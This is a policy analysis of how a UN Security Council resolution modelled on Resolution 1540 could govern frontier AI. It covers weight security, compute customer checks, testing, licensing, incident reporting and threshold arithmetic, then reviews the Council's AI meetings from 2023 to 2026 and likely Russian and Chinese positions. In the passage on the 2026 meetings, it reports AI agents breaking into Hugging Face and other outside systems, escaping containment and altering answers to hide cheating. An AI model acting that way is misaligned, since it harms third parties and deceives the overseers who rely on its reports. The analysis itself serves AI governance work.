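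- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, those two would initially make up the executive council and decide unanimously.

The Council could not adopt any of these texts unchanged, because they bind governments' own AI programmes as well as companies, and the last two depend on intrusive checks of a kind that Resolution 1540 avoided. It could, however, use the tentative draft's clause that a state must not "permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the training limit. Resolution 1540 also works this way, with the Council binding states and states binding companies.

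### Support for misuse and criminal law

The ban on helping non-state actors would be the simplest duty to carry over. The Council would decide that states shall not support non-state actors who try to use AI to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If the sponsors had secured a separate finding on cyberattacks, they could extend the ban to those as well. The duty would apply to governments, including their intelligence services, state laboratories and public computing centres, so states would not need to pass new laws.

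Banning support "in any form" is difficult because some developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download. A ministry that funds such a model makes it available to terrorists as well as students. Unless the clause required knowledge, opponents could call it a ban on publicly funded open models. Adding the word "knowingly" would remove that objection, but it would also excuse a government that ignored clear warnings. The clause could instead cover support that a state gives when it knows, or has good reason to know, the recipient's purpose.

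A resolution could also require new criminal offences, which parliaments would have to create and police and prosecutors would enforce. Outlawing the use of AI to build a biological weapon would add little, because a state that has carried out paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 already punishes the attempt, whatever tools the culprit uses. New offences could cover earlier steps, such as stealing a model's weights, removing its safeguards for a weapons plot, or selling access to someone the seller knows is planning to build a weapon.

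National laws against chemical and biological weapons offer better wording for this purpose than the EU's AI Act, which Baker points to as a general model for rules on particular uses because it prohibits practices such as social scoring. The Act is a weak template because its prohibitions do not deal with weapons and authorities enforce them mainly through fines.

Another limit of rules on use, which Baker identifies, is that they address deliberate misuse but do much less about malfunction or loss of control. An offence that required a human attacker's intent would have been little help when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. To prevent such events, a resolution would need to impose duties on the people who build and run the systems.

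### Security of model weights

An AI version of the safeguards in paragraph 3 would require developers to restrict who can copy a model's weights, record who accesses them, and protect the buildings and machines that hold them. Cloud companies would need similar duties, because developers often keep weights on rented servers. Each state would enact a security standard and give an authority the power to inspect and penalise.

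A resolution could borrow language from existing law. The EU AI Act requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for the largest general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. The Californian duty is narrower because it concerns what a company discloses about its own practices.

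A security duty has support well beyond those who want to halt AI development. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, promotes "nonproliferation" through compute and information security, alongside measures to keep the United States competitive. A government could favour this duty simply to stop rivals from stealing its companies' models.

The duty cannot cover weights that a developer has chosen to publish, so the Council would have to exempt them or restrict publication. An exemption limited to lawful publication would let each state decide what its developers may release. If one state permitted the release of a dangerous model, the duty would not cover that model's weights.

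### Customer checks by compute providers

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which many developers rent. A resolution could require states to make cloud companies verify who is renting large amounts of compute, who controls the customer and what the work is for. The companies would also keep records, refuse customers on sanctions lists and tell a national authority about very large training runs.

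This duty fits the 1540 model best. Because of the export controls in paragraph 3, governments are already used to making private intermediaries check their customers. Banks make the same kind of checks under money-laundering laws, which Al Ramiah and colleagues use as one of their models. Chips are also suited to supervision because, as Baker observes, they can be counted, tracked and withheld from particular buyers.

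The AI laws of the EU, California and New York do not require cloud companies to check their customers, so the templates for such a duty are mostly proposals that were never adopted. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify foreign customers and report certain large training runs by foreigners. Later that year California's legislature passed a bill requiring operators of large computing clusters to check their customers, but the governor vetoed it.

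A customer could still split a job among several providers, or order through shell companies, so that each provider sees only an ordinary order. To detect this, states would have to let their authorities combine reports, including reports from abroad, and Resolution 1540's general language on cooperation would not be enough to make them do it. The check also has little value against a company that owns its data centres, because the provider and the customer are the same firm.

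### Testing, licences and incident reports

A testing duty would apply to developers whose models exceed a set threshold of training compute. They would have to notify a national authority, test for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks before release. A stricter version would require a licence to train or release such a model. Baker lists both notice and approval before training among the possible international rules.

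| | EU AI Act | California's 2025 act | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Who bears the main duties | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main safety duty | Evaluate the model, test it against attack and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and report on risk assessments | Publish and follow a safety framework |
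| Deadline for incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Start of these duties | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

None of the three laws requires a developer to obtain official approval before training a model. A Council requirement for licences would therefore be new, whereas a duty to test and notify would have a precedent in EU law. Most governments would have to build the system from scratch. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that ten of the twenty have no binding provision on general-purpose AI. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of the 85 binding provisions in the sample. Even where rules exist, the bodies with enforcement powers are generally not those responsible for AI.

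*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contends that governments already have an obligation to regulate AI because of its possible threat to life. It relies on rulings that require states to regulate the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of dangerous activities. If that is right, sponsors could say that the resolution only adds detail to an existing duty. This would not settle whether states must require licences, because the same rulings let each state choose suitable means.

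Incident reporting has no real counterpart in Resolution 1540, under which states report on their laws and policies rather than on individual thefts or accidents. A new clause would need to require developers to report serious incidents to their own government, and that government to then warn any state whose people or systems were at risk. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident offers a model for warnings between states, and Baker raises the idea of a mandatory warning system for AI.

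The domestic laws show that details such as the deadline matter. A fifteen-day limit may suit an investigation into a near miss, but a warning is needed within hours if an agent has entered a foreign hospital's network. A sensible clause would require a brief notice immediately and a fuller report later, and would let companies withhold technical details that might help another attacker. This duty is much less demanding for a government than licensing, and the intrusions of 2026 give it a clear purpose.

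### Lawful companies and the word "non-state actor"

Resolution 1540 would not work if "frontier AI" simply replaced "nuclear, chemical or biological weapons" in its text. The 2004 resolution denies private groups weapons that they have no lawful reason to hold. Frontier AI developers are registered companies that sell to the public and often work for their own governments. A ban on non-state actors developing frontier AI would read like an order to close or nationalise the industry.

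The definition of a non-state actor, which depends on lawful authority, would not make clear which AI developers the resolution covers. Most have no government licence, because no law requires one. Their work is lawful only because nobody has forbidden it, and it is unclear whether this counts as acting under a state's authority. Governments could therefore disagree about whether the resolution covers every private laboratory or none.

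The drafter should use "non-state actor" only for terrorists, thieves and smugglers, and write the other duties to cover "persons and entities within their jurisdiction". This is closer to Resolution 1540 than it sounds, because states already carry out paragraph 3 by regulating lawful chemical plants, reactor operators, shippers and banks. Baker reaches the same solution for a treaty, under which states would bind private laboratories through domestic law.

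The rules could still cost an AI developer more than export controls cost a chemical company, which can usually obey them and go on selling most of its products. The frontier model may be the developer's main product, and a failed safety test could stop its release, so the developer would lobby against the rules. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) points out that the Council was built to deal with identifiable actors and conduct that it can attribute to them. AI involves private companies and systems that outsiders find hard to observe, which is another reason to leave supervision to national regulators.

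### No list to borrow

Drafters could not borrow definitions from existing treaties, as the sponsors of Resolution 1540 did in 2004, because no treaty specifies which AI models are dangerous. Nicolini finds that even the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which a group of states coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, does not regulate AI algorithms and handles hardware better than software.

Capabilities would be the natural basis for a definition, since the danger comes from what a model can do. The tentative draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but a customs officer or a prosecutor could not apply this definition. Tests for narrower abilities, such as giving expert help with a pathogen, would be more useful. However, they are generally run after training, and Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that they can miss dangers nobody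 thought to test for.

Compute thresholds are a cruder test, but regulators can apply them earlier because a developer can estimate the compute for a run before it starts. More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, though Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that it is an indirect measure of risk. A small model trained for biology could be more useful to a terrorist than a much larger one that writes advertising copy. The threshold is best used to decide which developers to examine, and exceeding it should not count as a finding that a model is dangerous.

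Someone would also have to keep the definition current. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five international security arrangements and concluded that AI rules would need to adapt quickly. It notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus and that other states have accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists. The 1540 Committee also decides by consensus, so if it kept a list of dangerous models, a member could block updates in the same way. Fixing a figure in the resolution itself would be worse, because each permanent member could veto a change.

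### The arithmetic of a compute threshold

A threshold in FLOP means little until one converts it into machines. The H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, has a rated speed of about 990 trillion operations a second, or close to 10¹⁵. Suppose that a training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so one chip contributes:

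990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

Dividing each legal threshold by this figure gives the number of chips needed for a hundred-day run. The tentative draft treaty prices 16 H100s at around $500,000 in 2025, which allows a rough estimate of the cost of the chips alone.

| Threshold | Where it appears | H100 chips for 100 days | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California, New York | About 29,000 | About $900 million |
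| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | About 2,900 | About $90 million |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Training ban in the draft treaty | About 290 | About $9 million |
| 10²² FLOP | Reporting duty in the draft treaty | 3 | About $90,000 |

The number of chips needed to train a model depends on the time available. Doubling the training time to 200 days would halve the number, and faster chips would reduce it further. The legal duty should therefore depend on the total compute used in a training run, with chip counts used only to find sites worth monitoring.

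Thresholds for facilities need the same care. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that some proposals cite a capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster, the group of linked chips on which a model trains. That is about 101,000 H100s at their rated speed. A cluster of 29,000, well below that threshold, could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a hundred days. If a drafter copied both figures, the resolution would require a licence for the model but exempt the facility where the developer trained it.

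At a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, few states would have anything to regulate. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that about 75 per cent of the computing performance in their dataset was in the United States and 15 per cent in China, leaving about a tenth for all other states. The dataset was incomplete, and these shares will have changed since. The largest system in the study, Colossus in Tennessee, had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025, roughly seven times the number in the example.

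The purpose of a universal rule would be to prevent developers from escaping American or Chinese rules by moving, so most governments would be enacting a law that applied to nobody on their territory. That purpose is reasonable, but it does not require every state to set up an elaborate licensing office. States without large clusters could begin with a duty to notify other states before one opens, and add inspectors once it has opened.

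A lower threshold would create political difficulties as well as more work. The tentative draft treaty would place any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s under international monitoring. Universities and medium-sized companies in dozens of countries could own one. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent use, so the threshold leaves a wide safety margin. The Council would find it hard to justify that margin as a proportionate response to terrorism.

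### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years and about 10²⁵ three months after that, within reach of the 2,900 chips in the example. A resolution with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would then not cover a model as capable as those it once covered.

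The estimate is uncertain and may not hold for the abilities that worry governments most. But Resolution 1540 has stood for more than twenty years, and even a much slower rate would make a fixed threshold useless over that time. The threshold would also cover more models as chips became cheaper and developers trained larger systems. It could eventually cover many harmless products while missing efficient dangerous ones.

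Compute used after the main training run creates another gap, because a developer can train an existing model further for a particular task at a fraction of the original cost. The tentative draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for this stage. It also counts operations in a way that stops developers from reducing the total by using less precise arithmetic. A Council resolution is unlikely to contain such detail, but national laws would need it for the threshold to work.

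Regulators can change compute thresholds. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can do this without sending the whole law back through Parliament. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering a threshold when a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than its predecessors. The draft treaty would let the agency's director-general make an urgent change at once, subject to approval by the executive council within thirty days.

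The Council could keep thresholds for testing and notification flexible without creating an agency by requiring each state to set its own, review it every year and explain the choice publicly. The resolution might recommend a starting figure in a non-binding paragraph. National thresholds would be easier to agree on than a single global number, though a government that wanted to attract developers could set a lenient one. A binding maximum would prevent that, but it would again raise the question of who could change it.

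### Copies of the weights

The oldest method of non-proliferation is to count and guard dangerous material. If someone steals a kilogram of uranium, the inventory is a kilogram short, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Nicolini points out that AI models can spread worldwide at minimal cost without passing the customs officers and export inspectors that states rely on to control weapons materials.

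Resolution 1540 has always faced a milder form of this problem. Someone with a small sample of a pathogen can grow more, and the resolution's reference to "technology" covers designs and technical data as well as objects. Controls on biological weapons can also fail badly when nobody checks compliance. Wasil and colleagues recall that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite the treaty against them, which had no system of inspections. The United States later rejected a proposed verification method partly to protect proprietary information, and AI companies would raise the same objection to inspectors seeking access to their model weights.

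After a model is stolen or openly released, a state can punish the thief or ask websites to remove the file, but it cannot be sure of recovering every copy. Criminal law and incident reports would still help the authorities respond, but testing before release, secure storage and checks on large compute purchases would do more to prevent the loss. A resolution should therefore use its firmest language for these preventive duties.

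Even customer checks have a limit that nuclear safeguards do not share. A company may need 29,000 chips to train a model, but a thief who has the weights needs far fewer to run it, so a check that applied only to very large orders would not cover the thief's purchase.

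## What the Council's AI meetings from 2023 to 2026 produced

Between July 2023 and November 2026, the Security Council held four formal meetings on AI and one on technology and conflict. No resolution or presidential statement on AI is known to have followed any of them. No government is known to have asked the Council to vote on duties for frontier AI like those in Resolution 1540.

| Date | Presidency and chair | Format | Briefers |
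|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom: James Cleverly, foreign secretary | Briefing | António Guterres, UN Secretary-General; Jack Clark, Anthropic; Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| 19 December 2024 | United States: Antony Blinken, secretary of state | Briefing | Guterres; Yann LeCun, Meta; Fei-Fei Li, Stanford University |
| 24 September 2025 | Republic of Korea: President Lee Jae Myung | Open debate | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio; Yejin Choi, Stanford University |
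| 23 September 2026 | France: Jean-Noël Barrot, foreign minister | Briefing | Bengio; Sam Altman, OpenAI; Dario Amodei, Anthropic; Clément Delangue, Hugging Face |
| 24 November 2026 | Latvia: President Edgars Rinkēvičs | Open debate | Guterres; Mirjana Spoljaric, Red Cross; Jenna Russo, International Peace Institute; Frederick Humphries, Microsoft |

All five took place under the agenda item "Maintenance of international peace and security", because AI has no item of its own. The subject therefore tends to come up only when the member holding the monthly presidency wants to discuss it, according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). Neither a briefing nor an open debate has to end in a decision. At a briefing, invited experts address the Council and its members respond. An open debate also lets states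 without a seat on the Council speak.

Members also hold informal Arria-formula meetings, at which the Council cannot adopt anything. Security Council Report counted 23 meetings on technology between 2016 and 2025. Nearly two-thirds were in this format, a preference it attributed partly to political sensitivities.

### The meetings of 2023 to 2025

Britain chose a broad subject for the first meeting, the opportunities and risks of AI for international peace and security. Clark argued that governments should not leave the development of AI to companies and needed to be able to test the models themselves. Zeng wanted humans to stay in control of AI-enabled weapons. Guterres welcomed a proposal from some states for a new UN body to administer agreed rules and monitor how states and companies followed them. He reminded members of this in December 2024, according to the UN transcript of that meeting.

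In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted a much smaller version of the idea, creating the scientific panel that Bengio now co-chairs and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue lets every state take part, but neither can inspect developers or make rules.

At the American meeting in December 2024, the two scientists mainly wanted wider access to AI. LeCun, whose company was then releasing open-weight models, said there was no evidence that existing systems posed an existential risk, or a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He asked governments to align their regulations so as not to hinder open-source models. Li proposed a multilateral research institute that would pool computing resources and set norms for responsible development. A government that opposed a resolution on AI and biological weapons could quote LeCun's remarks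 about risk, although he was describing the systems of 2024.

Two months before that meeting, on 21 October 2024, all fifteen Council members agreed to a presidential statement, drafted by Switzerland, on how scientific developments affect peace and security. They affirmed that such developments must be consistent with international law, acknowledged risks as well as benefits, and promised to take scientific advances into account more systematically. The statement deals with science in general and puts no new duty on any state. In March 2026 Security Council Report could find no other Council text devoted to technology.

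The question closest to Resolution 1540 came up on 4 April 2025 at an Arria-formula meeting, a format that cannot lead to a decision. According to the United Nations notice, Greece, France and South Korea asked how the UN, including the Council, could respond in practice to initiatives on the responsible use of AI, "especially through regulation, non-proliferation" and measures against the diversion of AI capabilities in the military domain. Armenia, Italy and the Netherlands co-sponsored the meeting.

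South Korea then held the first open debate on AI in September 2025. Guterres told members that AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript. This is very close to the concern behind Resolution 1540. He also called for coherent global regulation, but for military AI he urged governments to start a dedicated process based on his report to the General Assembly.

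Bengio warned at that debate that a few companies or countries could gain too much power, that criminals and terrorists could misuse the technology, and that people could lose control of it. He supported international "red lines" (agreed prohibitions on unacceptable risks), which more than 200 experts had endorsed that week. He also wanted investment in verification technology, because rival governments would not trust each other's promises. Choi asked for smaller models and shared public computing resources so that more countries could take part in research.

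Members disagreed about whether AI governance should be centralised or left to national frameworks, according to *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*, a summary by CADE, a civil-society project. Developing countries repeatedly raised the fear of being left behind, as Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, recalls in *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. This fear matters for any resolution that involves compute, since checks on large customers could look like a new way of keeping technology from poorer countries. China defended access to dual-use technology for a similar reason in 2004. Sponsors would probably need a clause protecting peaceful access, and some governments would also want money and training.

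### Four signatures in December 2025

During its two-year Council term, which ended on 31 December 2025, Slovenia said at one briefing that the Council's role should complement the General Assembly's work on AI governance, and proposed raising AI within the Council's existing mandates, according to Slovenia's website. At an informal meeting, it went a little further and said it was ready to consider "concrete actions by the Council", but its example was for the Council to recognise that AI, particularly in weapons systems, must comply with existing international law.

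On Slovenia's last day as a Council member, Denmark, France and Greece joined it in signing its *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security* (2025). The four governments recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace and committed themselves to keeping AI's implications for it under consideration (to "remain seized" of them, in the usual UN phrase). They said that AI can enable cyber and information threats, and urged states and others to work together to anticipate, assess and address new risks.

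The four governments' statement took no position on how to govern AI. Pytlak thinks this was deliberate, because it let interested members follow the security effects of AI without reopening the argument over whether regulating it is the Council's role. That reading is sensible, but the omission also shows how little four like-minded governments were willing to put in writing. The statement has no legal force and does not speak for the Council. Four members are five short of the nine votes that a resolution needs, and Slovenia lost its vote the day after the statement was issued. Denmark and Greece will leave the Council at the end of 2026.

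### September 2026

France's meeting on 23 September 2026 was the Council's first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Security Council Report (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Speakers at earlier meetings spent much of their time on battlefield uses, disinformation and unequal access.

The events of the summer explain much of the change. Hugging Face investigated the July attack and counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days. OpenAI had also confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. Clark could only warn the Council in 2023 about what such systems might do, but two of the four briefers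 in 2026 ran companies whose models had broken into other people's computers, and a third ran a company those models had attacked.

No Chinese company briefed the Council. A French official named the four speakers the day before the meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), and reports of the meeting list the same four. The line-up does not show whether France had invited any Chinese developers. The Council therefore heard American companies argue for testing and reporting, but did not learn whether their Chinese competitors would accept the same rules.

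#### What the briefers asked for

Bengio made the most demanding request, that governments license frontier AI. He told members that the agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated attacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. He said the companies admit that their products carry catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solution. He also rejected their claim that they are trapped in a race, saying that "the race is not a law of nature" and that they could choose to slow down.

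A licence would force them to make that choice. Licensing is mainly a job for national governments, but Bengio told the Council that it faced a threat "that none can contain alone", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). His point is the better argument for involving the Council, because the summer's intrusions crossed borders.

Amodei's list was longer and easier to turn into separate clauses. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), he wanted international agreements against using AI to make biological weapons, shared standards for testing models, better ways to evaluate and verify them, and a system for reporting serious safety incidents across borders. Resolution 1540 already covers much of the first item, so the testing and reporting items would add more to it.

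Amodei also told the Council that he expected what he calls a country of geniuses in data centres if progress continued for a year or two, "perhaps less", according to Asharq Al-Awsat. If he is right, a treaty negotiated at the normal pace would arrive too late, and the argument from speed that helped to pass Resolution 1540 would apply again. But he is forecasting his own industry's progress, and governments have reason to want an independent view before they legislate on the basis of his forecast.

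Altman wanted governments to take the main decisions, which he told members "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He asked for standards on capabilities, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting, and said that governments accountable to their people should write them through democratic processes. The Council is an awkward place to do this because not all of its members are democratic.

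Delangue asked for more openness across the industry and said little about legal duties. He also complained that some reports of AI incidents frighten people needlessly by describing the software in human terms and using science fiction images. This complaint has some bearing on the legal question, because a finding of a threat to the peace should rest on what the systems did and could do again.

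#### What Britain and France said

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the executives had told governments plainly that preventing disasters could not be left to the companies alone, and that "they are right". He then announced that Britain would put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Britain had been the first country to bring AI to the Council, but it chose another forum for its next step. The G20 includes all the leading AI powers and has no veto, but it works by consensus and cannot make binding decisions.

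Barrot compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and said the international community must now regulate AI as it once had to regulate the atom. The comparison suggests a treaty and an agency, since governments dealt with nuclear energy that way and the Council adopted Resolution 1540 only decades later. Barrot called for an international framework, but press accounts do not report either minister asking for a resolution. If neither did, US opposition to a global regulator at the same meeting may be one reason.

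### The expert group and the November debate

On 23 October 2026 the Council gained an informal expert group on technology, peace and security at the initiative of Latvia and Greece, according to an article in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, *Русия среща нов противник начело на Съвета за сигурност* (2026). The group gave the two countries a way to keep the subject going between presidencies, and they planned its first session for November, under Latvia's presidency.

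Security Council Report had recommended such a group in March. The NYU Center on International Cooperation lists the lack of regular access to technical expertise first among five gaps in the Council's handling of AI. It also judges that the permanent members do not agree enough to create a formal committee or a new agenda item. An informal group is therefore about the most the Council could be expected to create. The group cannot adopt anything, but its members could compare incident reports and test results, the evidence that sponsors of a resolution would need.

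Latvia's ambassador, Sanita Pavluta-Deslandes, told reporters that the Council did not intend to establish global rules for AI and that this task remained with the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. Her statement counts for more than a similar remark from a government that wanted less discussion, because Latvia, an elected member, had made technology the main theme of its presidency.

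The open debate on 24 November dealt with resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. Representatives of 85 states and six international organisations took part, according to VietnamPlus' *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026). Most of the discussion was about drones, autonomous weapons, disinformation, and the use of AI in mediation and peacekeeping, so frontier AI was a smaller part of it than in September.

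Guterres nevertheless made his most specific request so far about frontier systems. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asked governments to agree on common baselines for these systems, common methods of evaluating and verifying their risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He wanted a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with credible and independent oversight, and said companies must be held accountable, as they are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. But he told governments to pursue this through the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel, which the General Assembly had created. He said the Council had a "special duty" to stop competition over new technology from destabilising peace, without proposing any measure.

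His record on autonomous weapons suggests that such requests may go unmet. He told the Council in December 2024 that new prohibitions must exist by 2026, and repeated the deadline in September 2025. In November 2026, with about five weeks left, he was still asking governments to open negotiations.

Rinkēvičs called for developers to test models before public release, for independent evaluation, and for sharing information about incidents, according to Mixnews' *Быть на шаг впереди рисков* (2026), a report from Latvia. His list closely matches Amodei's. An elected Council member and a frontier developer asked for the same three things within two months, which is modest evidence of where agreement might start.

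India came closest to the language of Resolution 1540. Its ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, called the misuse of AI by terrorists and non-state actors "a matter of grave concern", according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). India also wanted technology to respect sovereignty and not to deepen inequality. In 2004 it had shared the concern about terrorists but still objected to the Council making law, so its concern about AI misuse does not imply support for a binding text. Vietnam asked for meaningful human control, risk assessment and transparency, especially where AI affects decisions about the use of force, according to SGGP's *Vietnam ready to join UN states in responsible use of emerging technologies* (2026).

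### Calls for rules and calls for a resolution

By late November 2026 no member was known to have tabled a draft resolution on AI. A private draft could exist, because members often circulate texts among themselves long before submitting them. After the Council's first open debate on cybersecurity in June 2021, Estonia prepared a draft presidential statement and consulted the other members one by one. They broadly supported its aims but disagreed about how international law applies in cyberspace, and some feared that a Council text would interfere with talks in the General Assembly. Estonia dropped the draft, even though it was not binding and dealt with a subject on which states had already agreed several reports.

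Hürriyet Daily News summed up the executives' message in September as an appeal to the Council to establish international safety standards. The requests it lists are less direct. Amodei asked for "agreements", which bind only the governments that accept them. Altman asked for standards from democratic processes, Miliband looked to the G20, and Guterres looked to the Global Dialogue. The licences Bengio proposed could come from national law alone. None of them is reported to have asked the Council to act under Chapter VII or to impose obligations on every state. A "framework" could be a treaty, a voluntary code or a resolution, so supporting one does not commit a government to vote for a resolution.

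Some governments have opposed Council rules on technology. In the cybersecurity debate of June 2024, Egypt warned that the Council "should not be utilized as a legislative body" on questions that need an inclusive process. Brazil had argued a year earlier that another forum for cyber talks could make consensus harder, though it accepted that the Council might respond to specific incidents with real effects on peace. Both were discussing cyber operations, but their objection would apply at least as strongly to AI, where the General Assembly's two new bodies have barely begun work.

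The NYU Center on International Cooperation sees value in the meetings even though they produced no text. It argues that when states repeat an idea such as "meaningful human control" in the Council and the General Assembly, they gradually help to form customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. This is plausible for human control over the use of force, which governments now mention at nearly every meeting, but much less so for duties on frontier developers. Few states impose such duties by law, their laws differ, and nobody at these meetings claimed that international law already required every state to pass one.

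Britain and France both want international rules and could each submit a draft at any time, but neither is known to have begun the kind of negotiation with the other permanent members that the United States opened in 2003.

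## How Russia, China and the United States would vote

Britain or France would have to open that negotiation with Russia, China and the United States, each of which can veto a resolution. None of the three has said how it would vote, since there is no draft. The forecasts in this section are inferences from their speeches on AI in the Council and their votes on comparable drafts. They concern a full AI counterpart to Resolution 1540, a text under Chapter VII requiring every state to make frontier developers test their models, secure the weights and report serious incidents, and to make large compute providers check their customers.

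### Russia

Russia has objected to the Council taking up AI since the first meeting on the subject, in July 2023. Its representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned then whether AI was within the Council's purview and suggested several years of expert discussion first, according to Digital Watch's *Insights from UN Security Council’s AI meeting, key takeaways* (2023). In December 2024, according to the United Nations transcript, Russia said that the Council was not the right format for discussing AI as a separate subject, because fifteen members should not keep a global issue to themselves. It also said that the Summit of the Future, held three months earlier, had outlined a UN structure for AI that did not include the Council.

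Russia explained its position most fully in September 2025. Its representative said it was hard to see how such a general topic fit the Council's mandate to maintain peace and security, and complained that Western states hold too many Council seats and might use them to preserve their technological lead. Russia wanted states to discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks in the UN's new permanent forum on information security, and military AI in the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons and the UN Disarmament Commission.

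According to the United Nations transcript of that debate, Russia called it "at the very least premature" to bring the effect of AI on non-proliferation to the Council. It had said nearly the same in December 2024. This remark should worry a drafter more than any other in the debate, because AI-assisted weapons are the subject on which sponsors would have their best legal case.

Russia's complaint about seats is partly right. France, the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark, Greece and Latvia hold six of the fifteen seats in 2026. But six votes are not enough to adopt a resolution, and the regional distribution of seats was the same in 2004, when Russia co-sponsored Resolution 1540. Russia did not think then that the membership disqualified the Council from making law for everyone. It seems to raise the objection when it dislikes the subject or distrusts the sponsors.

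Russia has cited first the lack of agreement in other forums, and then agreement in one of them, as a reason for the Council to wait. In 2025 it said that Council action was premature because the specialised bodies had not yet agreed even on terminology. In early September 2026 the Geneva group adopted a consensus report with a working definition of autonomous weapons. Alexander Repkin, Russia's deputy permanent representative, then told the Council that it should not undermine this progress, according to *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI.

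Repkin did say that Russia had no objection in principle to multilateral dialogue on AI, including study of its consequences for international peace and security, provided it was between governments, open to all and based on consensus. He also accepted that states should find and reduce errors in algorithms and data, and prevent violations of international law in the development and use of AI. Shang and Tan likewise report his view that each state should decide for itself what forms human control takes. Resolution 1540 also left the choice of laws to states, so Russia objects more to the Council imposing duties than to the form of those duties.

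In December 2024 Russia also accused the United States of a double standard, writing rules for others while exempting itself. It cited the US Commerce Department's decision that month to blacklist four more Russian technology companies, including NtechLab, which makes facial recognition software. Russia would probably view a duty on compute providers to check their customers the same way. If the duty let American cloud companies refuse anyone on an American sanctions list, Russia would be voting to give those lists the Council's approval.

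Russia's stated condition is consensus among all states, which no Council vote can provide. An abstention would therefore mean that Russia still objected but chose not to block the resolution. It did this in November 2025, when it abstained on Resolution 2803, the American text on Gaza, after circulating a rival draft. Arab governments supported the American text, and a veto would have set Russia against them. Sponsors of an AI resolution would need similar support from Africa, Asia and Latin America before they approached Russia. The text would have to leave military AI to the talks in Geneva and mention no sanctions lists except the Council's own. It should also avoid endorsing the AI summits held at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, which Russia says do not reflect the views of all those affected.

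### China

China has seen a role for the Council from the beginning. In July 2023 its ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that misuse of AI by terrorists or extremists "will pose a significant threat to international peace and security", according to the official record (United Nations, *Maintenance of international peace and security*, 2023). His wording is close to the finding that Article 39 of the Charter requires. Zhang also said that people should be able to press a "pause button" at critical moments, and that leading companies should avoid developing technologies that may have serious negative consequences.

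He proposed a much milder role for the Council itself, which could study the effects of AI in conflicts and add to the UN's tools for peace. He wanted countries to be free to govern AI in ways that suited their own conditions, and expected the international community to work gradually towards guiding principles. He did not suggest in the speech that the Council should impose duties on all states.

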